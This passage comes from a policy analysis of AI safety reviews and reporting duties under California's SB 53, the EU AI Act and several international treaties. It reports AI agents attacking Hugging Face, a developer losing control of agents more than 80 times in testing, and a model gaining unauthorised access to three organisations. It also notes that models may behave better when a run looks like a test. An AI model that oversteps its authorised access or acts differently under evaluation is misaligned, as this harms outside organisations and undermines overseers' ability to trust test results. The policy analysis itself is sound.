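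Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had made a precise promise. A company that promised to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to catch, so developers may benefit from vague frameworks unless the state insists on detail. A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define "material". A company that releases a model every month or so could launch one under a changed framework before the public has seen the changes.

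SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). The title page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

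The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and put rapid development ahead of safety. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, a state with subpoena powers struggled to get information that OpenAI's staff already had.

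### The EU's first questions

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission sent its first requests for information to some makers of the most advanced models in late August. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety advice and how they monitor use after release. It left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. So the EU started with the managerial approach and kept its penalties in reserve.

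In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyberattacks (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on the 9th). These included the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, Uuk reports.

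In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act's research exemption may protect the companies, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk.

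After four months of enforcement powers, there was no public finding that either company had broken the rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator, but a long time in the AI industry. The Commission also relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including their evaluation results.

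### How little time a review has

OpenAI's releases in June, July and September were one to two months apart, and by the end of September it had considered releasing another version of Astra. At that pace, even a two-month evaluation is often too slow. Evaluators can reuse some work when two models are similar, but they first have to check that the new one has no changes that matter. The AI Office is asking experts about "embedded" evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*). If that means placing evaluators inside a developer, the evaluators could start before a model is finished.

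Few public figures exist on what a frontier review costs. The nearest one is for monitoring models as they run, rather than testing them before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. This gives an idea of how much extra computing a developer may need if a review finds a serious danger.

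Delaying a release can easily cost more than the tests. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold above which SB 53 treats a developer as large, and a new model would add 10% to that. Each week of delay would cost about $1 million in revenue, which is also the maximum fine for one violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose the same amount in about two hours if its new model also added 10%.

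Even so, companies do not always put speed first. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newer Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). An internal review had apparently changed a deployment decision at one of the most competitive companies in the field. But OpenAI's models had attacked another company two months earlier, and the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law two weeks earlier. Another failure would have been unusually damaging, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would do in a quieter year.

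### Reviews that reveal little

A developer can finish a review on time and still learn or disclose little. It may examine one danger closely and skip another. OpenAI allegedly did this with Astra, rating it "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, but giving no rating for loss of control. It released the model despite the "critical" rating, as SB 53 allows. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the "critical" level. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule that its own model is about to trigger, but outsiders need to see those reasons to judge whether the new rule is better or just more convenient for the company.

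Reviews can also come too late. According to the attorney general, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while it trains and experiments with them. Hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. To be useful, a review of such a model needs to happen before the first internal test that could reach the internet.

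Small tests often miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, evaluators who watch 300 runs have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a popular model may run millions of times a day. Models may also behave better when a run looks like a test than they would in real use, so even a large sample can give a misleadingly clean result. A report that gives only "no dangerous behaviour found" is nearly useless unless it also includes the number of runs and how realistic they were.

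### Smaller developers

California's law has produced little evidence about small developers because it requires little of them. Those with revenue of $500 million or less need not include a catastrophic-risk assessment in their transparency reports (Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*). Even these firms are small only in revenue, since training a model large enough to fall under the law costs at least tens of millions of dollars.

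EU law covers many more companies, and some have not properly completed even simple paperwork. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. Euractiv reports that many had given only sketchy information or none, and in August the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies don't need safety evaluators to fill in this form. But a detailed answer could help copyright owners sue, so some companies may have stayed silent out of caution. It is unclear how many of the companies questioned were small.

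The White House scores are another reason not to blame size alone. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Among those ten, the younger AI firms (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged roughly 40%, as did the group of Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, even though Apple could have afforded any evaluation it wanted. The forum's guidance may have helped its members, or the companies that cared most about safety may have been the ones that joined. Some of the promises also made little sense for companies that mostly use other firms' models.

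A small developer's needs depend on the danger being tested. Almost any firm could afford something like the Nigerian fraud test. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists who are rare everywhere and do not charge small firms less. The shortage of these specialists is an obstacle even for firms willing to run such tests.

### Deployers

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system usually knows more than the vendor about the people the system will affect, but less about how it works. From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

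Deployers can complete much of this assessment themselves, including how often they will use the system, on whom and under whose supervision. They will probably struggle to assess the risk of harm. A welfare office can describe its applicants, but to find out whether the system wrongly flags those with irregular incomes, it has to rely on the vendor's evidence or run its own trial.

The welfare office can run such a trial without access to the inside of the model. Suppose a vendor claims that its system makes errors in 5% of cases, and the office runs it on 200 old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. If the claim is right, the office should see about ten errors. If it sees 20 or more, the claim is probably wrong for its applicants, because a system with a 5% error rate would make that many errors less than 1% of the time. At ten minutes a case, checking the answers takes about 33 hours.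 The office also needs reliable old cases and a contract that lets it test the system before it pays.

Unlike many regulators, a deployer can also act on a bad result by refusing to buy. That power weakens once the deployer has signed a long contract or dismissed the staff who did the work before. A review that starts after procurement may therefore come too late to change anything, even if it is complete and honest.

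### Do mandates burden small firms most?

Industry usually objects that review costs are largely fixed and so fall hardest on small firms. A $100,000 review takes 0.02% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 5% from one that earns $2 million. Large companies may benefit if the expense keeps rivals out. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but a company that already employs evaluators can bear stricter rules more easily than a new competitor can.

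The objection has less force against existing frontier laws, which exempt almost every small firm. SB 53 does this with tiers based on training operations and revenue. But a model can be dangerous even if its maker earns little. A new company with rich investors and no sales could train a model as capable as Astra without having to do a catastrophic-risk assessment. Tiers based on what a model can do would fit the danger better, but someone would have to test the model to know its tier, and small firms would again face the cost. Training operations are a cruder measure, but a developer knows the number before testing begins.

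Templates reduce a different burden, that of working out what the law requires. Uuk reports that the Commission has drafted one for the rights assessment, plans to turn it into an automated tool and is asking deployers to try it first. A small firm would no longer need a lawyer to interpret each section, but it would still need evidence to put there. A template helps firms that are willing to comply but unsure how, and it makes missing answers easier to spot, but it gives reluctant firms no new reason to fill it in. Companies left the training-data summaries undone even though the EU had given them a form.

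Relying on vendors' evidence could save the most money. If a $200,000 evaluation serves 1,000 customers, each customer's share is $200. As adopted, Article 27 lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an assessment the provider has already done. But the vendor chooses what to test and wants the sale, and its test subjects may not resemble the customer's. A small deployer could sensibly take the vendor's evidence on how the model works and spend its own time on a trial with local cases. That arrangement fails if the vendor won't share the evidence. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the firms that build products on other companies' models. These firms could presumably use it to complain about missing documents. A hospital or welfare office that only uses a finished product has more leverage before it signs the contract than after.

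## When reporting duties change behaviour

Asking firms and governments to report on their own conduct costs much less than inspecting them, and most major treaties rely on it. A duty to report could lead to more AI reviews in four ways, each of which can fail.

| How a report could help | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| To write it, officials must list their systems and notice which ones lack a review | Nobody files, or someone ticks "nothing to declare" without looking |
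| Publication gives journalists, rivals and affected people something to check | The contents stay secret or are too vague to check |
| Comparison embarrasses those who do worst | Everyone awards themselves a high score |
| A reader spots a problem and sends help or a penalty | Nobody reads it |

AI rules are too new to provide much evidence on any of these, so most of it comes from treaties on other subjects.

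### Biological weapons: more reports, few readers

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. They still disagree about whether filing the reports is compulsory.

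For decades, most members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) didn't file their annual confidence-building reports. The share filing first passed one half in 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) in *BWC confidence-building measures*. A record 113 states, about 60% of the membership, filed in 2024, and 108 had already filed by 12 September 2025, according to a 2025 background document from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's administrative office. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, the unit's chief told delegates in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 67 of 189 members met the April 2025 deadline, though that was up from 39 in 2020.

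The unit has run 55 training events since 2022, mainly for states that file rarely or never, and it launched a new online filing system in 2024. Either may have helped. But people from 145 member states attended the training, which leaves few untrained states for comparison. The COVID-19 pandemic may also have made governments more interested in biological risks.

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and found some support for the idea that writing a report forces the writer to take inventory. Many delegations said that gathering the information helped them understand their own laboratories and laws, find the right contacts and spot gaps. People who agree to an interview about these reports probably value them more than most, and the researchers did not check whether anyone closed the gaps.

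The interviewees also said the first report takes far more work than later ones, because officials can update the previous year's version. One proposal, led by Japan, would let a new filer start with a single form and add others over time. Updating an old report also makes it easy to avoid a fresh inventory, and the cover sheet has a "nothing new to declare" box for each form.

Some obstacles to reporting have little to do with skill. In many countries, the official who writes the report has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. An official asked to list every AI system in a government would face the same problem, which training would not solve. In small administrations, the same few people often write the reports for several treaties. Bhutan told the 2025 meeting that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, more than a lack of political will, according to CBW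 Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

Few people use the reports. When the unit polled about 60 national officials at a workshop, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% said they hardly or never did. The unit has four staff and no mandate to analyse the contents. Outsiders can't do much of that analysis instead, because only 31 of the 104 reports filed in 2023 were public, although the unit's website, *CBM Report Submissions*, lists every state that has filed. Many more states can therefore file reports without making it much clearer whether anyone is obeying the treaty.

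### Torture: what repeated questioning adds

The UN Convention against Torture requires each member to file a report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. A committee of independent experts reads each report, questions the government's representatives about it, and publishes recommendations.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tested whether self-reporting and review reduce abuse, using data on 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. States that take part might have improved anyway, so Creamer and Simmons estimated each state's chance of a review in a given year from its wealth, institutions, human rights record and past reviews. They then weighted the data to make reviewed and unreviewed states similar in these respects. The outcome was each state's score two years later for protection from torture and related abuses, such as disappearances.

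A single review was associated with a gain of 0.150 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Undergoing one more review than an otherwise similar state was associated with a statistically significant gain of 0.235. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the military and police leadership. The weighting can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as a government's private wish to improve. A hidden advantage of slightly more than 0.1 among reviewed states would make the result insignificant at the 5% level.

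The reviews seem to work partly by giving people at home a chance to press their government. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports", alternative accounts from outside groups, for each state report. Local groups sent more of them than international groups did in all but two years. In 15 Latin American countries, newspaper coverage rose sharply in the year of a review. In 2009 the committee urged Chile to adopt the treaty's definition of torture, and the president proposed a law within months. That bill failed, but legislators cited the recommendation when they introduced another in 2014, which became law in 2016. Pressure that took seven years to work would be useless for reviewing one AI model, though it might still improve the rules for later models.

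Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America for this part because its press and civil society made the mechanism plausible. Protest is riskier under autocracies, which often file whitewashed reports. Simmons describes a similar limit in the political scientist Xinyuan Dai's theory that treaty information helps voters punish governments. The information helps only if enough voters care about the treaty.

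By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 member states had never filed a report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. The committee has begun to review such states without a report, so failing to file no longer guarantees that they avoid questions. An AI regulator could likewise set a hearing date in advance and hold the hearing whether or not the developer files. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article on the same treaty, found that whether a state files depends heavily on whether its neighbours do, as well as on its capacity and commitment. This suggests that comparison with peers influences reporting.

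### Health: a missed deadline and flattering scores

The International Health Regulations are a closer analogy for AI because they require governments to build capacity. All 196 parties must have "core capacities" to detect and respond to outbreaks, including laboratories, trained staff and data systems. The deadline was June 2012, and a state could ask for up to two extensions of two years each, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The first extension required a justification and a plan.

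*Toward a Common Secure Future* reports that only 64 of 193 states said they had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, while 81 asked for more time and 48 did not respond. The World Health Organization gave all 81 until 2016. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* lists competing priorities, limited international support and weak oversight among the reasons scholars have given for the failures. The states' reports revealed the shortfall but didn't provide the money or staff to fix it.

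Even the 33% may be too high, because states assessed themselves. In 2016 WHO introduced the joint external evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's capacities. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) explains that this evaluation is voluntary and should happen every four to five years, while the self-assessment is compulsory and yearly.

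Early self-assessments and external evaluations looked very different. In 2016, 127 countries gave themselves an average of 75 out of 100 for emergency preparedness, but external evaluators gave 74 countries an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*. The scales and the sets of countries differ, so these averages can't show exactly how much states exaggerated. The average self-score also fell to about 70 in 2017, when 163 countries reported. If weaker countries were slower to file, the 2016 average was higher partly because it left them out.

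*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* made a fairer comparison by matching 1,445 pairs of scores that 93 states received from the two methods in the same year. Self-scores were higher overall between 2016 and 2023, but in the latest editions, from 2022 and 2023, the average difference was no longer statistically significant for 25 of 28 indicators.

States may have become more honest because outsiders were checking, or the newer forms may be clearer. The study also covers only states that accepted an external evaluation in the same year, and a government expecting evaluators has a good reason to score itself carefully. The results can't show how honest the other hundred or so states are.

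Self-scores are still useful for deciding whom to visit first. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matching self-scores and external scores, so countries that rate themselves low usually receive low external scores. An AI regulator could start with the firms that report the weakest reviews. It should also visit some firms at random, because otherwise a firm could avoid attention by exaggerating the quality of its reviews.

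### Who could supply the missing information

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains why some treaties have inspectors while others rely on complaints. The two most important conditions are whether the victims of a violation can easily see the harm and who caused it, and whether their own government wants to protect them.

Trade rules need few inspectors because exporters notice when a foreign country blocks their goods, and their governments are usually glad to complain. Governments badly want to know about secret nuclear weapons programmes, which do no visible harm until it is too late, so they pay for international inspections. Torture victims know what happened to them, but their own government is responsible, so campaign groups have to carry the information abroad. Pollution is often hard to trace, and governments also want to protect their own industries. Groups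 such as Greenpeace expose some violations, but they pick their cases and miss many others.

Dai did not write about AI, but the same two conditions suggest who could report different AI harms:

| Who is harmed | Can they see the harm and its source? | Would their government speak up? | Likeliest source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company attacked by another firm's AI agents | Often | Usually | The company itself |
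| A job applicant rejected by hidden software | Rarely | Sometimes | Auditors, researchers or a regulator with access |
| A person refused benefits by a government system | They see the refusal, but perhaps not the software | Often not | Courts, journalists and campaign groups |
| The public, from a dangerous ability nobody has used yet | No | Probably, if it knew | Inspectors or evaluators inside the developer |

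The attack on Hugging Face fits the first row, since OpenAI learned of it from the victim. But a skipped review may harm no one for years, so there may be no victim to report it. Those who know about it are mostly employees, customers and assessors. In New York, several auditors knew of clients who had paid for a bias audit and then withheld it. A law could expose such cases with little effort by requiring auditors to send the regulator a one-line notice whenever they finish an audit. That would not expose an employer that never hired an auditor, so protection for whistleblowers would still matter.

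Outsiders may also improve official reporting. In the International Labour Organization, representatives of workers and employers sit on the committee that examines governments' reports. According to a record Dai cites, governments submitted more than 80% of due reports every year except during the Second World War. Under seven environmental treaties, by contrast, only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. The treaties differ in many other ways, so the committee's membership can't explain the whole difference.

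### Public AI records in Canada and the United Kingdom

Since 2020, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using a system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The assessment is a questionnaire of about 100 questions that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as expert review and a human making the final decision. The department must publish the results.

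By April 2024 the public list had only 18 entries, The Canadian Press reported, although researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University had counted 303 federal uses of AI. The Treasury Board replied that the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions. Some of the 303 tracked whales or invasive plants, so 18 out of 303 is not a compliance rate, and neither is the 5% in New York. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, including many outside the directive. Outsiders can now pick a system from the register and ask why it has no assessment, much as they can use the US federal inventory to question exemptions.

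The United Kingdom asks for less. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. A record describes the tool's purpose, data, risks and any impact assessments, but a department can publish it after the tool is in use. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In late November 2024, The Guardian reported that no department had published one since then. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough.

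The government published 14 records about three weeks later. The total had reached 33 by January 2025, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still considered too few. The timing suggests that press attention helped, though officials must have been preparing some of the records already. The records give outsiders useful information about tools that departments already had, but there is no sign that the pressure led any department to carry out a new review, withdraw a tool or otherwise change a deployment decision.

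### Incident deadlines

New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After the attack on Hugging Face, a report within 72 hours might have helped other companies protect themselves from similar attacks, but a report after 15 days would probably have come too late. A developer may not understand the cause within three days, though, so a regulator could ask for a few facts immediately and a full explanation later.

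Neither deadline helps if the developer doesn't know what its model has done, and a deadline that runs only from discovery gives the developer little reason to look. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, which helps explain why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law.

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, usually after deployment, so they can't show that a developer reviewed its other models. But a regulator could respond to each incident by asking for the review of the model involved and checking whether that review had considered the danger. SB 53 also has a duty closer to reporting on reviews, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months by default.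 The public doesn't see these summaries, so their value depends on whether state officials have the time and skill to read them.

### Designing a report that someone will use

The evidence is strongest for repeated review by people who question the answers and hear from outsiders. There is also evidence for external checks on self-assessed scores, though it comes mainly from states that volunteered for them. The evidence for short forms and public lists of non-filers is weaker, but both require few resources.

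A standard form for an AI review could fit on one page. It would list the system, its purpose, the assessor, the dates of the review and of deployment, the main result, and what the developer changed because of it. A computer could compare the two dates to flag every late review. Delegates to the biological weapons talks warned that longer forms could mean fewer submissions, so the developer could keep the full review until a regulator asks for it. The official who fills in the form for a government would need the legal power to get answers from other departments.

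A regulator can list non-filers only if it knows who should have filed. Treaty bodies know this because they know their members. AI regulators usually don't, which is another reason to require yearly declarations from organisations that think they are exempt.

A regulator can read the forms without a large staff. If it receives 1,000 a year, spends half an hour on each, and chooses 50 for a 20-hour check of the full review, the work takes 1,500 hours, roughly one person's working year. That person would need enough expertise to recognise a bad review, and checking a frontier model's review would take far longer than 20 hours. But for ordinary systems, a small regulator could read everything it asks for, and it should reduce its reporting requirements if it can't.

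## Whether money, training and time raise implementation

Reporting can show that a government has no assessors, but it doesn't fix the shortage. The managerial model's remedy is to provide money, training and more time, which two environmental treaties have tried for decades. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is the closer precedent for AI because it requires a risk assessment before certain imports. The Montreal Protocol imposes a different kind of duty, since it requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but its fund is the usual example of aid that worked.

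### A treaty that requires review before import

The Cartagena Protocol covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered maize seed. It came into force in September 2003 and has 173 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). The United States, which grows more genetically modified crops than any other country, is not a party.

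The full procedure applies to the first shipment of an organism that someone will release into the environment, for example by planting it:

1. The exporter notifies the importing country's competent authority in writing.
2. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notification.
3. Someone assesses the risks. The authority can do this itself or require the exporter to do it and pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notification, the authority approves the import (with or without conditions), refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline.

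Grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, and organisms bound for a sealed laboratory are exempt from this one.

An authority's failure to reply does not count as consent. This protects a country that has no assessors, but it also keeps out products that might be useful there. An AI treaty with the same rule could leave a hospital without a good diagnostic tool because the government had no one to review it. The rule would also be harder to enforce for AI, since customs officers can stop a shipment of seed but not a model that people use through a website.

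### Frameworks on paper

Many governments had no authority or law for this, so the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran a project to help them draft national biosafety frameworks. A framework sets out a country's policy, its laws, who handles applications and how the public can take part. The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), through which mainly rich states pay for environmental projects in poorer ones.

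The project began in 2001 with a grant of $26.1 million for up to 100 countries. Watts (2017), in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, checked UNEP's final evaluation of it for the GEF. By the end of the project, 98 countries had finished a framework, rising to 123 after two extensions. The evaluators graded a sample of 37 frameworks and found 23 at least moderately satisfactory.

Far fewer of the drafts became working systems. In 2016, nine years after the project closed, the evaluators judged that 25–30% of countries had moved steadily towards implementation. Another 40–50% had some parts, such as a law or an authority, but lacked others, such as regulations and procedures. The remaining 25–30% had taken no significant steps. Even the countries that moved steadily had help beyond the drafting project. The GEF had also paid fifteen countries to turn their drafts into working rules, in projects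 that ran between 2002 and 2011 (UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* (2012)). It later approved 37 more projects for implementation and related work, according to *Financial Mechanism and Resource Mobilization* from the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the protocol's parent treaty.

Part of the problem was the project's limited goal. A 2005 evaluation found that managers had scaled it down to a finished draft, without the actual mechanisms in place. The training was mostly four-day workshops for 60 to 100 people, which could do little more than introduce the subject. About a third of the GEF's money across the project and its two extensions went to administration.

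The project also treated very different countries much alike. Spending inside the sampled countries ranged from $100,000 to $200,000 and did not correlate with the quality of the framework. This is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because the range was narrow and no country in the sample got, for example, $2 million. The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) found that the help worked in countries that already had some experience with biosafety, but less well in those with little. If the same holds for AI, a standard training package will be less effective for the governments that most need it.

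### What the biosafety reports show

Parties to the Cartagena Protocol report on their own progress every few years. The CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) compiled the reports that had arrived by January 2020:

| What parties reported | Share of those that answered |
|---|---|
| They have permanent biosafety staff | 94% |
| They assessed the risk of at least one organism in the reporting period | 61% |
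| Their laws and other measures are fully in place | 55% |
| They have enough staff | 47% |
| They have predictable and reliable funding | 35% |
| They received a notification of a planned release | 21% |

All the western European and similar states that answered had their measures fully in place, compared with 30% in Africa and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean. No African, Latin American or Caribbean party said its capacity-building needs had been met.

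Among countries that reported both times, the overall share with full measures rose from 47% to 55% in about eight years. In the earlier round, 143 countries reported and 36% of them had full measures, according to the CBD's *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012). That implies a share of only about 16% (8 of 50) among the countries missing from the later comparison. Countries with the weakest administrations were the most likely to drop out, so the situation in 2020 was probably worse than the table suggests.

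By January 2020, parties had published 2,134 import and use decisions in the treaty's online database, and 96% of them came with a risk assessment, up from 79% in 2012. This is about the closest any global treaty comes to a compliance rate for pre-deployment review. But it counts only decisions that governments took and published, and the CBD had no data on whether the assessments met the protocol's scientific requirements. The work was also unevenly spread among parties. Of those that had assessed any organisms, a quarter had done 100 or more assessments and 29% had done fewer than ten.

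Most authorities had little chance to practise. Only 19 parties said they had received a notification of a planned release, and only 15 had decided on one. If the first difficult application arrives five years after training, even well-trained assessors may have left or forgotten much of what they learned. AI authorities are unlikely to lack cases, since companies release AI products far more often than new crops.

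More time has not led every party to adopt biosafety measures. In June 2026, 18 parties were working under formal plans to adopt their first measures, and eight more had yet to submit a plan, according to the CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The committee saw only limited progress on legislation, despite its own efforts and some financial support, which it admitted was small. It observed that technical staff can help draft a law but cannot make a parliament pass it. More training for those staff would not remove that obstacle.

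Poverty does not always explain why a country has not reported a competent authority. The committee listed 13 parties that had not provided details of one, including Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. These three could afford an authority, so they probably gave it low priority or never sent the information.

Money did seem to help with a smaller task, filing national reports. Belize and Libya had failed to submit two rounds of reports, and the parties formally cautioned them. Both then accepted GEF funds and filed. Papua New Guinea received the same caution and offer of funds but has still not filed. The caution and the money came together, so it is unclear which led Belize and Libya to file.

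### How the ozone fund works

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries money and time. Rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries that used little of them per person had to freeze their consumption in 1999 at its average level for 1995–97, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. The intermediate dates mattered because they made it possible to see that a country was falling behind years before the final deadline.

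The Multilateral Fund began work in 1991. Developed countries pay for it roughly in proportion to their UN dues, and they agreed to provide $965 million for 2024 to 2026. A committee approves the spending. It has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, so neither side controls the spending alone.

The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying minus any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory was going to spend $300,000 on new equipment anyway. A line that works without CFCs costs $800,000 but saves $100,000 in running costs. The incremental cost is $400,000, and the factory pays the rest. The country and the committee agree on the sum under common guidelines, which stops a factory from charging the fund for a general upgrade. An AI fund could use the same test, paying for the assessor and the trial but not for the system under review.

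The fund also pays for national ozone units, which are small government offices that license importers, collect data and prepare projects. Nearly every developing country has one. The fund renews the grants every few years, and UNEP runs regional networks where the units' staff compare their work.

Almost all members now report every year, unlike in the early 1990s, and developing countries had almost entirely given up CFCs by the 2010 deadline. The protocol's procedure for dealing with missed targets also contributed to these results.

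However, payment did not guarantee honest compliance. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, although the fund had paid China to shut down its CFC production. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the increase because CFC-11 stays in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but a skipped AI review leaves no such trace.

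### How much credit the fund deserves

Market changes made the fund's work much easier. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, some of which were cheaper. Manufacturers in developing countries that wanted to sell refrigerators in Europe or North America had to give up CFCs whatever their own government did. As rich countries closed their plants, the old chemicals also became harder to buy.

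Trade rules added pressure to join the Montreal Protocol. It bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a government that refused to join risked losing its suppliers. The Cartagena Protocol allows trade with non-parties as long as it is consistent with the treaty's aims. A ban would hardly have been feasible, because the largest exporter of modified crops was outside the treaty.

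Downs and colleagues' criticism that the treaty was shallow is fair for rich countries. But consumption in much of the developing world was still growing in the early 1990s, so the later phase-out there was a real change. How much the fund contributed to it is a matter of judgement, because the fund, the substitutes and the trade ban all arrived within a few years of each other, and there is no group of developing countries without the fund to compare against.

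Reporting is the best evidence that the ozone units helped, because cheap substitute chemicals can't explain why countries compiled customs records. But a country also needed data to keep its later phase-out timetable and its access to funding, so it had an incentive to report as well as an office to do it.

The two treaties also bought different things:

| | Montreal Protocol | Cartagena Protocol |
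|---|---|---|
| Main use of the money | Converting factories, closing production and paying for ozone units | Drafting frameworks and holding workshops, then separate projects in some countries |
| Duration | Continuous since 1991 | A project from 2001 to 2007, with later grants |
| What counted as success | Tonnes of chemicals no longer used | At first, a finished document |
| Work left afterwards | Mainly licensing, reporting and policing | A new assessment for each new organism |

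The ozone fund is also much larger, with a current budget of about $2.2 million a year for each of roughly 145 countries. The biosafety project spent about $44,000 a year per country, roughly a fiftieth as much. Most of the ozone money goes to industry, so the funding gap between the two treaties' government offices is much smaller, but the ozone fund was still a far more serious effort.

The last row of the table is the main reason not to expect an AI fund to repeat the ozone fund's success. A factory that has replaced its equipment seldom has a reason to switch back, so one payment can solve its problem permanently. AI review is much more like biosafety in this respect, because a review authority has to review every new system and its costs never end.

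### What remains when a project ends

Staff posts seem to last better than projects when outside money becomes scarcer. Between the two rounds of reports, the share of Cartagena parties with permanent biosafety staff rose by 8 percentage points, and by 17 points in Africa, while the number of parties that raised money from outside their normal budgets fell from 44 to 31. But an official with no laboratory or travel budget can do little, and more than half of the parties did not say they had enough staff.

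Workshops have a weaker record. The GEF also paid to train officials to use the protocol's online database. The GEF Evaluation Office (2010) rated that project's outcomes satisfactory but thought the benefits were unlikely to last. The database has since become more complete, which the CBD compliance committee attributes to its own repeated requests to governments. The evaluators may have been too pessimistic, or the training may have been useful mainly because the committee kept following up.

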